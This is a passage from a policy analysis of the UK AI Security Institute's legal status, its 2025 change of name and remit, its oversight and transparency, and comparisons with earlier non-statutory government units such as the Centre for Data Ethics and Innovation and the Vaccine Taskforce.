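American policy and the growth agenda are reasons not to put duties on companies, but they are not reasons to leave the institute's legal form unchanged, since changing it would have imposed nothing on OpenAI or Google. The two plans were dropped together because Kyle had put them in the same bill. The Tony Blair Institute had suggested that ministers might call a narrow measure "the AISI bill". A bill that dealt only with the AI Security Institute's status would have been easy to pass, since the Conservatives had founded the institute and Harper called it "the thing that we are doing well" in the June debate. The main obstacle would have been finding a place for it in the government's crowded programme of bills, and ministers had no pressing reason to make room for a bill about an organisation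 that was already working.

### The objections to conversion

Ministers never published a case against making the institute an arm's-length body. The most obvious objection is delay. If it had taken 23 months to set up, as ARIA did, a body that Kyle announced in late July 2024 would have opened in late June 2026, a few weeks after the Lords debate. But the institute could have carried on testing models as a directorate until then, so the loss would have been the time its leaders spent on boards, accounts and staff transfers. There is no good estimate of that time, though it could be considerable for an organisation with about a hundred technical staff.

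The Tony Blair Institute also warned against haste, but mainly over the duties on developers, because it thought thresholds and testing methods would change too fast to write into an Act. This is a much weaker reason to delay a clause creating the AI Security Institute, since that clause need not specify how to test a model.

Pay is a weak argument against making the institute an arm's-length body. A new employer outside the civil service would not have needed the Civil Service Commission's permission to hire quickly. The Treasury might have given the new body less generous allowances than the institute, but the terms it gave ARIA suggest otherwise. Recruits might have lost the civil service pension, but an Act could have let them keep it.

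There is more evidence for the objection about the remit, since the taskforce's first instructions were out of date within weeks. Kyle's description of the institute in December 2024 would have made a bad statute, because he told MPs that it should "focus entirely on predeployment safety issues" when it had already tested many models after their release. Tarassenko's later bill covered testing both before and after release. An Act with functions as broad as ARIA's would avoid most of this problem, but it would give weaker protection against a minister changing the institute's priorities. Kyle told the committee that he wanted clear objectives in law so that no minister could interfere with the institute, but ten weeks later he narrowed its remit himself by announcement.

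Supporters such as Adam wanted a statute to make that kind of change harder. Whether ministers should be able to redirect the institute depends partly on how often they do it well, and two changes in two years, one of them widely criticised, are too few to settle the question.

ARIA's late contact with regulators also gives some support to the objection about distance from ministers. Kyle seemed ready to repeat the mistake. When Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, asked how the institute, ARIA and the Regulatory Innovation Office would work together, he replied, "Those individual organisations will not interact." Gardner worried about gaps where one body hands responsibility to another, as happens in health when a product passes from the regulator that approves it to the one that inspects its use. The institute shares findings with the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre, and a breakdown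 in that sharing could be serious.

Parliament could reduce that risk by giving the institute a legal duty to share its findings with named departments and regulators, much as the Tony Blair Institute proposed. Such a duty would work better for finished results than for early ones.

Another objection, that companies might withdraw their cooperation, applies mainly to a regulator, and so to ControlAI's plan and the separate regulators that others proposed in 2026. There is thin but mildly encouraging evidence that companies would accept an independent adviser. Jack Clark of Anthropic and policy directors from Microsoft and Meta contributed to the Tony Blair Institute's paper, which recommended making the AI Security Institute independent. The paper's editors noted that contributors did not necessarily endorse every point, so the companies' participation shows at most that they were willing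 to discuss the idea.

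## The 2025 change of name and who sets the remit

In February 2025, a month after the government promised to make the institute a statutory body, Peter Kyle changed its name and narrowed its remit.

### Ten days in February

Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced the change on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of political leaders and defence officials. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he used the first person for each decision, saying "I am renaming" the institute and "I've instructed" it to take a leading role in testing models from any country. He mentioned the cheap and capable model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a few weeks earlier for anyone to download. He said the government could not discuss the test results in public but would share them with allies.

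The UK government's press release for the speech, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore uses of its AI in public services. It included a supportive quotation from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose models the institute tests.

The Commons had begun its February recess the day before the new name was announced. When MPs returned on 24 February, Kyle made a written statement, which goes into the official record without a debate or a vote, and a minister repeated it in the Lords. Kyle also wrote to Chi Onwurah, whose science committee published the letter on 12 March. Ministers had told Parliament about the institute's founding in much the same way, with a letter to the chair of a Lords committee on the day the institute opened (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*).

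Kyle gave Parliament two descriptions of the change on the same day. In the letter, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which reads as a decision about its future work. In the written statement, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on", which implies that the institute was not giving anything up.

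### The 2023 and 2025 remits compared

The 2023 column below comes from the founding paper, and the 2025 column from Kyle's speech, press release, statement and letter.

| Subject | November 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | To "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI | To build scientific evidence on "the most serious risks" |
| Chemical, biological and cyber misuse | First of four testing priorities | Still central |
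| Other crime | Not a separate subject | A new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office on fraud, child sexual abuse and other crimes |
| Bias and discrimination | Among the social harms to test for, with possible tools to find bias in training data | Outside the institute's focus and left to other DSIT programmes |
| Freedom of speech | Not mentioned | Outside the institute's focus |
| Privacy, psychological harm and effects on democracy | Among the social harms to test for | Not mentioned as research subjects |
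| Loss of human control | Fourth testing priority | Still in scope |
| Open models | To be considered alongside closed ones | A leading role in testing both, from any country |

Kyle was ruling out work on freedom of speech, which ministers had never included in the institute's remit. The nearest subjects in the founding paper were disinformation and the "filter bubble" effects of personalised assistants. At the same conference that day, the US Vice President, JD Vance, accused European governments of suppressing free speech. Kyle may have wanted to reassure the US government that the institute was not policing opinions. His stated reason was that the change matched what most people would expect such an institute to do.

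The new name also fits badly with the founding paper's definitions. In that 2023 paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology defined AI safety as preventing every kind of harm from AI, including psychological, social and economic harm. It defined AI security as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft and leaks. On those definitions, an "AI Security Institute" would have had a far smaller job than the one Kyle described, because he was using "security" to mean the country's security.

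In his letter, Kyle told Onwurah that other parts of DSIT were dealing with bias. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helped develop ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems, and the department's work on AI assurance, methods for checking that systems are trustworthy. As he described them, neither involved testing the newest models for bias, the part of the job the institute was best placed to do.

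### The critics and the reply

In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that ministers had left a range of harms unaddressed after promising to tackle them through the AI Safety Institute. Sunak had said in 2023 that it would examine risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Birtwistle accepted that security was an essential duty of government but, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, argued that AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment still needed to be understood.

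Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He worried that if the government stopped asking about the data that companies use to train their models, the largest internet platforms would decide the matter by themselves.

Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more worried about the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. She thought superficial testing in the name of security might clear AI systems for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be insulated from industry partnerships. The Anthropic deal in the same press release is an example of such a partnership, though she did not mention it.

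Bhatti, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, thought Kyle had changed too little. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, she argued for an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using the technology.

Kyle answered in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, supported him, saying the focus had been on security "from the start". The dispute continued, and in March 2026 Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat peer, complained in the Lords that the government had "conspicuously rebranded" the institute as it moved its language from safety to growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

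### Whether the work changed

The institute had studied bias in one of the three early projects described in its first full account of its testing methods (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Its researchers first repeated an earlier academic study of image generators and found that newer models still produced stereotypes. They then invented profiles of teenagers with varying hobbies, personalities, sexes and parental occupations, and asked a language model to act as a friend giving career advice. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. When the parents were less well off, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. The researchers chose career advice because biased answers could affect a real person's earnings.

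Kyle was wrong to tell Parliament that the team had "always" had the priorities he listed. But the institute had begun to move away from bias before he became Technology Secretary. In the same account, it said it would build on the study by concentrating on psychological effects and on how AI affects what people believe. When the AI Safety Institute reviewed its first year in November 2024, it listed "impacts on society" among its five areas of testing and did not mention bias.

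The institute continued to study most other social harms after the renaming. Its *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, listed six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science (mainly chemistry and biology), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The human influence team ran experiments on whether chatbots could deceive people or exploit their emotional attachment, and surveyed more than a thousand people about chatbots that behave like humans. Societal resilience, which the institute called a new activity for 2025, included over-reliance on AI and the effects of a changing labour market on economic stability. Birtwistle's fear that the institute would neglect jobs was therefore partly wrong. Bias was not among the topics listed in either area.

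Crime was a real addition to the institute's work. By May the institute had written a set of requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, run them through several models and used another model to grade the answers as substantial, unsubstantial or refusals. It acknowledged that these tests covered only single, text-based questions and measured a model's willingness to help, not whether the help would work. In July, almost five months after Kyle launched the crime team, the institute was still advertising for someone to lead its work, according to its *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*. It filed that blog post under societal resilience on its website, which suggests that the crime work developed alongside the research on social harms rather than replacing it.

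Kyle's claim that the work would not change is therefore roughly right about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and wrong about crime. On bias, he ruled out work that the institute had already mostly stopped. The institute did not publish staff numbers or budgets for each team, so outsiders cannot tell whether researchers moved from one subject to another.

### What a statutory remit would have required

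Because the institute was a directorate, Kyle did not need a parliamentary vote, a public consultation or a board decision to rename it. The institute had an External Advisory Board, but its members could only advise, and there is no public record of whether Kyle consulted the board.

A statute might have slowed Kyle down a great deal or hardly at all, depending on its wording. If an Act had turned the 2023 testing priorities into legal functions and said that the institute "must" assess social harms, including bias, he would have needed Parliament to amend it, either through a new Act or through regulations if the first Act allowed them. If the Act had said "may", as ARIA's does, the institute could have dropped bias without asking anyone.

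In the second case, Kyle's influence would have depended on his power to give directions. An Act like ARIA's would have let him give them only on national security grounds, which would hardly cover research on career advice. He could still have put pressure on the chair or attached conditions to the institute's grant. Under an Act like Great British Energy's, he could have ordered the change.

A statutory name would have been less of an obstacle to the 2025 change than it seems. ARIA's name is in section 1 of its Act, so only legislation can change it, but a statutory body can use a different name in public. Parliament created the Statistics Board in 2007, and it has called itself the UK Statistics Authority ever since.

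A statute would probably not have kept the bias research going, since a board drawn from the same field as the institute's leaders might well have made the same choice. But a board could have reversed that choice when a new model gave it reason to, whereas after February 2025 the institute's director would have had to ask a minister.

### Who chooses the research

Ministers set the limits of the institute's work, and its leaders have a good deal of freedom within them. For the first testing programme, they consulted companies and academics. They chose models by estimating how dangerous each might be from the computing power used to train it and the number of people who would be able to use it. In 2025 they gave three reasons for choosing a subject: it could cause severe harm or threaten national security, the most advanced AI made it worse, and a government-backed organisation was best placed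 to work on it. They also said "government priorities" would inform future additions.

Officials have reworded the institute's mission. By its first anniversary, the institute described its purpose as giving governments an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI. In July 2025 Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, told an MP that its purpose was a scientific understanding of the "risks posed by advanced AI", and that wording was still on GOV.UK in November 2026. Yet DSIT's 2025 tender notice, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, used the new name with the 2023 mission of minimising surprise. The institute would be less likely to have two missions in the same year if an Act set out its purpose.

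The chair has influence but no formal power over the remit. Hogarth chose much of the early direction because Sunak trusted him. When Kyle narrowed the remit, Hogarth endorsed the decision in the press release. If he had objected, he could have argued in private or resigned.

Developers also influence what the institute researches, because it can examine an unreleased model only if the owner agrees. The institute can still test models after release, as anyone can, and the instruction to test open models from any country mostly concerned models that needed no permission.

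### Who decides what to publish

The founding paper promised "publicly accountable evaluations" but said the institute would share its findings "as appropriate". In February 2024 the institute said it would publish only some of its results, leaving out companies' proprietary information and anything sensitive for national security. It keeps its methods confidential so that developers cannot prepare their models for the tests. In its 2025 research agenda it left out all details of its chemical and biological work.

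The institute has good reasons for much of this secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen would be useful to others who want to make one. But the secrecy also makes the institute hard to check, since outsiders cannot tell whether it withheld a particular result to protect the public, a company's trade secrets or a minister.

The role of companies in these decisions is the least clear. The government has published its memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Parallel Parliament, but not the terms on which each company provides models for testing, so it is unclear whether a company can block a finding or only correct errors and remove trade secrets. In January 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, was asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access that Google DeepMind had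 given for Gemini 3. He would not confirm which companies had, replying that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament).

Ministers can also decide in favour of publication, as Burnham did with the directors' letter of November 2026.

### What staff may disclose

The institute's staff are civil servants, so the Civil Service Code forbids them to disclose official information without authority, and this duty continues after they leave. The Official Secrets Act 1989 also makes some damaging disclosures a crime, including those about defence, intelligence and international relations. Details of a company's model would often fall outside those categories. A researcher who leaked them would still face dismissal, and the company might sue for breach of confidence.

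A researcher who believed that ministers had suppressed an important result would have few safe options. Civil servants can complain to the Civil Service Commission if they think someone is asking them to break the Civil Service Code, and employment law protects some disclosures in the public interest, but not those that are themselves crimes. Staff at a statutory corporation would not be bound by the code, and the Official Secrets Act would generally cover them only if ministers added the corporation to it by order. It is not public whether the institute's staff also sign undertakings to particular developers.

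### Freedom of information

Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, DSIT normally has 20 working days to answer a request about the institute. In September 2024 somebody asked how the institute had chosen the guests for a conference in San Francisco and how much public money it would spend on them. A week later, DSIT released part of the information in its *Response* (2024). The requester complained that the answer was incomplete and asked again, and DSIT disclosed more within ten days.

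Requests about AI companies can also yield information. In March 2026 a consultancy learned through one that the department had run no trials under its memorandum with OpenAI, more than seven months after signing it, according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026).

Test results would be much harder to obtain, because several exemptions cover them. Departments can withhold information that would damage national security (section 24) or commercial interests (section 43), if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the interest in disclosure. They can also withhold information that a company gave them in confidence (section 41), and anything that came from GCHQ or the other security agencies (section 23), for which there is no public interest test.

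Two decisions from late 2025, neither about the institute, suggest that the Information Commissioner often accepts DSIT's reasons for withholding information when requesters appeal. In the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), the Commissioner let DSIT use the national security exemption to withhold information connected with the 2024 general election. In the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), the Commissioner let it withhold records of ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment, partly on commercial grounds. No comparable public decision covers a request for the institute's test results, so it is unknown how the Commissioner would weigh the public interest in knowing about a dangerous model against its maker's commercial interests.

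DSIT also relied on section 36 in the Amazon case. This exemption protects the effective conduct of public affairs and applies only if a "qualified person" reasonably believes that disclosure would cause harm. In a government department, that person is a minister, who could therefore give the opinion needed to withhold an awkward document about the institute, subject to the public interest test and an appeal. In a separate public body, the qualified person is often its own chief executive or chair.

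Parliament can ask questions directly, but it too depends on the department. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for its inquiry into AI and the future of work. On 7 September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the request had gone unconfirmed until that week (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The institute had then offered a date in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne sent a copy of his complaint to Narayan. Civil servants give evidence to select committees for their ministers and under their direction, so Narayan could have told the institute to find another date.

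## Three other units that had no statute

In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute urged ministers to make the AI Security Institute independent, and warned them about the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier unit that never got the independence ministers had planned for it. The centre lasted a little over six years. The histories of this centre, the Vaccine Taskforce and the American centre for testing AI give some idea of what happens to a unit that ministers can change without legislation.

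### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

Theresa May's government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018 to advise it on how to govern data and AI. That June, in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018), ministers said they would "seek to place it on a statutory footing as soon as possible". They called this "critical" to the centre's long-term capacity, independence and authority. Because legislation would take time, they decided to open the centre first and legislate afterwards.

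Margot James, the digital minister, told the Commons that the centre would get its statute as soon as there was parliamentary time, and that ministers fully intended it to be "totally independent of the Government in due course", according to UK Parliament's record of the exchange.

By November the promise of a statute had more conditions. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), the response to the consultation, made it "subject to securing the necessary approvals and legislative space". The more than 100 organisations and individuals who had replied strongly supported a statute, though most thought it should wait until the centre had tried out its functions. In the meantime the centre was an advisory committee of the department, staffed by the department's civil servants, and its chair had to agree each year's work programme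 with the Secretary of State. As safeguards for this period, ministers promised to answer the centre's main recommendations within six months and to lay its annual report before Parliament.

In July 2020 an MP asked whether the government still planned to make the centre an independent statutory body. John Whittingdale, the minister responsible, replied only that its future functions were under consideration and would inform decisions about its status (UK Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2020). He announced the decision in a written statement in September 2021 (UK Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2021). The centre would now concentrate on "operationalising government's data and AI policy", for which its status as an expert committee was "adequate". He also ended its separate reporting to Parliament.

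Whittingdale's reasoning was sound in that a team carrying out ministers' policy does not need independence from them. But it was ministers who had replaced the team's earlier job, which did need independence. The promise of a statute had lasted a little over three years.

The centre moved to DSIT in early 2023, and its advisory board of eight outside experts, including Jack Clark of Anthropic, was closed that September. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported that the department closed the board without a public announcement. Neil Lawrence, the interim chair, told the outlet that nobody had discussed it with him beforehand, and another member said they had learned of it at short notice in about August. The department said that the members had fixed terms and that it now wanted advice from a wider group. UK Parliament's *Centre for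 Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023) records a minister giving a peer the same explanation. Both accounts can be true, since the terms did end and ministers chose not to renew them. Ministers had been looking for a permanent chair in September 2021, but the board still had an interim chair two years later.

Whittingdale, who had withdrawn the promise of a statute, came to the last meeting on 5 September 2023 to thank the members. According to the minutes, published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023), they told him they were worried about how the centre's work would be supported "amidst competing priorities on AI within the Department". Earlier in the meeting they had raised concerns that the AI summit and the Frontier AI Taskforce were leaving too few staff for the centre's work on algorithmic transparency. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute two months later, so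 the institute's early growth came partly from drawing staff away from another unit with the same legal status.

In February 2024 the centre became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, with the same remit. The government's announcement called it a "directorate". Eleven months later DSIT broke the unit up. The unit's blog post of 22 January 2025, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology*, announced that its public sector work was moving to the Government Digital Service, its AI assurance work to a new AI Opportunities Unit and its public attitudes research to a team working on digital inclusion. Nine days earlier DSIT had announced that the AI Safety Institute would become a statutory body.

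In October 2025 an MP asked how many people were doing the unit's former work, and where. The minister, Ian Murray, replied that DSIT had "disbanded" the unit "as a distinct directorate", that other policy teams had absorbed its functions, and that the Government Digital Service had no direct equivalent, according to UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025). The day before, in another answer published by UK Parliament, he had listed the Government Digital Service among the places where the work continued. Both answers may be accurate, but an MP could not work out from them how many people were still doing the work.

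In his February 2025 letter to Onwurah, Kyle named two programmes as dealing with bias. The centre had developed both, and the department had dispersed the centre's staff a month earlier.

How much was lost is debatable. The team had about 30 full-time staff in March 2023, according to UK Parliament, and about 33 a year later, before the break-up. One of its main projects, a standard for publishing details of the algorithms that public bodies use, did better after the board was gone, because ministers made it compulsory for government departments in February 2024. The clear losses were the separate report to Parliament and the outside board, which kept minutes and whose members were appointed through the public appointments process.

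A former senior official at the centre partly agreed with the Tony Blair Institute that the centre lacked independence, telling The Record that staff had assumed it would get a statute or arm's-length status. But the official put more weight on the turnover of ministers. By 2023 the centre was on its fourth Prime Minister and seventh Secretary of State, and the later ones "weren't invested in what we were doing". A statute would have kept the centre open without making those ministers read its advice.

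### The Vaccine Taskforce

The Vaccine Taskforce, on which ministers modelled the AI taskforce, had much the same legal position. According to Kate Bingham's witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wanted a dedicated team outside the health department to obtain Covid vaccines. The government put the team in the business department in spring 2020, initially with a small group of civil servants who knew little about the pharmaceutical industry. Bingham, a venture capitalist who invests in drug companies, chaired it from May to December. DSIT, which later took over the business department's responsibility for science, described the taskforce to the inquiry as "a temporary unit".

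Ministers dismantled the Vaccine Taskforce in two steps. On 1 August 2021, after a short written statement to Parliament, it became a joint unit of the business and health departments. Vaccine supply went to health and manufacturing stayed with business (UK Parliament, 2021). In June 2022 the health secretary announced that the joint unit would end. Markson (2022) reported that its staff would join a new directorate in the UK Health Security Agency, which the government said would preserve the taskforce's skills and way of working. The Office for Life Sciences, another government unit, took the manufacturing work. The merger took effect on 1 October 2022, two and a half years after the taskforce began.

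The people who had run the taskforce thought the government had discarded the abilities it had built up. In late 2022 Bingham told MPs that "systematically things are being dismantled", according to the UK Parliament transcript. When she left, her first recommendation had been to appoint an independent chair with industry experience, supported by a board, to hold the vaccine work together, but ministers had not done so. As an example of the dismantling, she cited the Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre, a plant the taskforce had helped to expand. The government had allowed its sale to an American company, Catalent, which then suspended spending on it.

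Clive Dix, who succeeded Bingham, was harsher in January 2024, telling the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he had seen "a complete demise of all the activities that made that thing work". He also criticised the government for cancelling its contract with Valneva, which was developing a more traditional type of vaccine, before its trial results arrived. He and Bingham had written a report on how to continue the taskforce's work, which proposed a national vaccines agency, but the government did not publish it. The BMJ reported that Jenny Harries, the head of the UK Health Security Agency, told the same committee a month later that she had not previously seen the recommendations. She said her agency had set up a centre for evaluating vaccines and would create something, though not a vaccine taskforce.

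Bingham and Dix were defending their own work, but they did not claim that everything had been lost. Bingham thought Britain was "marginally better" prepared than before Covid, with more manufacturing capacity and a laboratory at Porton Down that could test vaccines against new variants. The government was also negotiating a long partnership with Moderna, which ministers expected to start making vaccines in Britain in 2025. Harries's admission is still hard to explain away, because her agency had taken over the taskforce's main functions sixteen months earlier and she had not read the taskforce founders' advice on how to continue them.

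The taskforce's formal closure seems to have done less damage than what came before it. Dix dated the decline from April 2021, eighteen months before the merger. Ministers cancelled the Valneva contract that September. By then the taskforce's first two leaders had left, and the emergency that had made it the Prime Minister's priority was easing. A statute would have done little to prevent any of this, since ministers could also have cancelled a statutory vaccines agency's contracts or cut its budget.

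In December 2024 a Lords committee called for a "peacetime vaccines taskforce", according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *UK needs robust vaccine development sector to prepare for next pandemic*. In her April 2026 *Module 4 Chair’s Statement*, Heather Hallett, who chairs the Covid inquiry, praised the "excellent work" of the temporary taskforces and wanted governments to be able to set them up quickly in the next pandemic. Between pandemics, she recommended that a standing panel of pharmaceutical experts oversee preparations, and warned that the country must not allow its capability "to wither".

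### The American centre

The American centre is the closest comparison because it does the same job as the institute. Joe Biden's administration announced it as the US AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Congress created NIST by statute in 1901 but passed no law establishing the new unit, so the Commerce Secretary could rename or redirect it without changing the law.

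Its budget has been about $10 million a year (roughly £7.4 million), about an eighth of what DSIT planned for the British institute in 2026/27. Congress named the unit in the 2024 budget and set aside up to $10 million for it, though the department could have spent less. British MPs, by contrast, have never had a separate figure for the institute to vote on.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day he took office in January 2025. The unit's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the following month. In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the unit the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety" four months after Kyle had done the same in Britain. Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation. He told the centre to be the industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing, examine foreign models for hidden dangers, and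 resist foreign rules that he thought would burden American companies.

The testing changed much less. The centre kept its work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, and its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued. In September 2025 it published a critical assessment of DeepSeek's models. Lutnick's instructions on foreign models resemble what Kyle had asked of the British institute, and both governments kept the national security work. Lutnick also told the American centre to argue against other countries' regulation, a political task that Kyle did not give the institute.

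Members of Congress had already tried to give the unit a statutory basis in 2024, through the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House. Both bills cleared their committees. That October more than 60 companies, universities and non-profit groups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to pass such a law by the end of the year, but both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The House bill would have called the unit the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, which suggests that the word "safety" was losing favour even among the unit's supporters before Trump won the election.

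The companies' letter is relevant to the British argument about conversion because two of the developers that lent their models for testing wanted the tester to have a statute. They may have hoped for a weak federal body instead of strict state laws, but they at least did not think that making the tester permanent in law would harm their relationship with it.

### How the three compare

| | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Vaccine Taskforce | American centre |
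|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2018, in the culture department | Spring 2020, in the business department | November 2023, in NIST |
| Plans for a statute | Promised in 2018, withdrawn in 2021 | None; its former leaders proposed an agency | Two bills in 2024, neither passed |
| Time to first change of remit or home | Almost 3 years | About 16 months | 19 months |
| Who decided | Ministers | The Prime Minister, then the health secretary | The Commerce Secretary |
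| What happened | DSIT split it between three teams in January 2025 | Two other bodies absorbed it in October 2022 | Renamed and redirected |

Kyle changed the British institute's name and remit 15 months after it opened. The Vaccine Taskforce was about the same age when ministers moved it, and the American centre was older when Lutnick changed it.

Legislators did not vote on the change in any of the three cases. Ministers reassigned the work rather than closing a unit and dismissing its staff. They usually gave an assurance that the work would continue, and some of it did. The institute is therefore more likely to be merged into other bodies than abolished outright. Its cyber testing could go to the National Cyber Security Centre, for example, and its research on chatbots to whichever department was responsible for online safety. Each transfer might look sensible on its own, and nobody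 would have to defend closing the institute.

The two British units also lost their independent voices before they stopped being separate units. The data ethics centre had no report to Parliament from 2021 and no board from 2023, and the Vaccine Taskforce lost its outside leaders well before the merger. Signs of decline at the institute could therefore include ministers not replacing advisory board members when their terms end, and interim holders staying in senior posts for long periods.

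The centre never got its promised statute, and that is the most discouraging precedent for the institute. In both cases, ministers gave independence as a reason for legislating, started or continued the work without a statute because it was quicker, and then let the plan lapse while the unit carried on. If Burnham's ministers revived Kyle's promise, these precedents would be a reason to judge it by whether they introduced a bill.

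The institute does have some advantages over the data ethics centre. It is far bigger than the centre ever was, with more than 100 technical staff and a budget set out to 2030. The intelligence agencies and allied governments also use its results, which makes it useful even to a minister who does not care about its mission. The centre mostly produced guidance, which ministers could ignore without anyone outside Whitehall noticing.

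### How far to trust the comparison

These three units were chosen because they declined, so they can show how a unit without a statute declines but not how often it happens. Other units without a statute have lasted. The Migration Advisory Committee has advised governments of both parties since 2007, and the Office for Life Sciences, which took over the Vaccine Taskforce's manufacturing work, dates from 2009. The Audit Commission had an Act of Parliament and closed anyway. A proper test would take every unit that departments set up in a given period and compare how many with and without a statute were still doing their original job ten years later.

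The three units also differ from one another. The Vaccine Taskforce was temporary by design, so its closure is weak evidence about the future of a unit that ministers described as long-term. The American centre passed between two parties that disagreed sharply about AI, whereas both main British parties have supported the institute.

Easy endings are arguably also a strength. By October 2022 Britain had its vaccines, and a statutory taskforce with a chief executive, a board and a headquarters would have had good reason to look for new work. The guarantee that keeps ARIA open until 2032 would be a nuisance if ARIA failed. DSIT could also fairly argue for splitting up the data ethics centre, because the Government Digital Service already had a data ethics team, and specialists who sit with the people building public services may influence them more than an advisory unit can. Hallett's approval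 of taskforces that governments can set up quickly is another argument against requiring a statute, since governments would create fewer units, and more slowly, if each one needed an Act.

Bingham and Dix did not dispute that the emergency work was finished. They argued that the taskforce had also built up relationships with companies and knowledge of which vaccines might be needed next, and that this work had no natural end. Almost all of the institute's work is of this second kind. Developers keep releasing new models, and each needs new tests, so a minister could not call the task complete, as one could once the government had bought enough vaccine. A minister could still reasonably end the institute by giving its work to a regulator with legal powers, or by deciding that outside auditors could do it better. Either successor would need the institute's researchers and unpublished methods,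 and Harries's evidence suggests that officials do not reliably pass even a written report from one organisation to the next.

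## The abolition of DSIT and the move to the Cabinet Office

The institute changed department in July 2026. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour Prime Minister that month and abolished DSIT on his first day in office, according to the business magazine Raconteur. According to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026), the change was still in progress on 21 July and raised questions about the future home of the Government Digital Service. The next day the UK government published its fact sheet, which assigned DSIT's work to three departments.

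| DSIT's work | New home |
|---|---|
| Science, research and support for innovative firms | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (the renamed business department) |
| Government Digital Service, telecoms, online safety | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| AI strategy, AI in the public sector, the institute | Cabinet Office |

Burnham reorganised the Cabinet Office at the same time. He created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines No 10 with the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve the Prime Minister and Cabinet most directly. This office includes a new AI Taskforce, which runs the government's overall AI strategy with support from a Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The taskforce is separate from the 2023 taskforce that became the institute. The government assigned the institute to "the Cabinet Office" without being more specific,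 so it is unclear whether the institute belongs to the new office or to the rest of the department.

Four units left the Cabinet Office in the same reorganisation that brought the institute in, because Burnham wanted to "slim down the centre of government". The Office for Equality and Opportunity went to the housing department, the Public Sector Fraud Authority to the work and pensions department, the Office for the Impact Economy to the culture department, and the Investment Security Unit to the business department.

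### The legal steps

A Prime Minister can make most machinery of government changes without legislation. Departments headed by a Secretary of State are generally not established by statute, and Rishi Sunak created DSIT in February 2023 without an Act. Most Acts, like ARIA's, give powers to "the Secretary of State" without naming a department, so a power can pass from one department to another without a change to the law.

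The Ministers of the Crown Act 1975 covers the steps that do require legislation. Ministers draft an Order in Council, which the King formally makes on their advice. The order can make a new Secretary of State a legal person who can own property and sign contracts. It can also move contracts, property and debts from one minister to another, and transfer powers that an Act gave to a particular minister. Such an order normally takes effect without a vote, although either House can annul it. Both Houses must first request an order that formally dissolves a department. Governments seldom need such an order to close a department like DSIT, since they can move its ministers, staff and functions elsewhere.

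These orders usually take effect some time after the change itself. DSIT's staff had been working for the new department for about three months before the order that gave its Secretary of State a separate legal identity took effect in May 2023.

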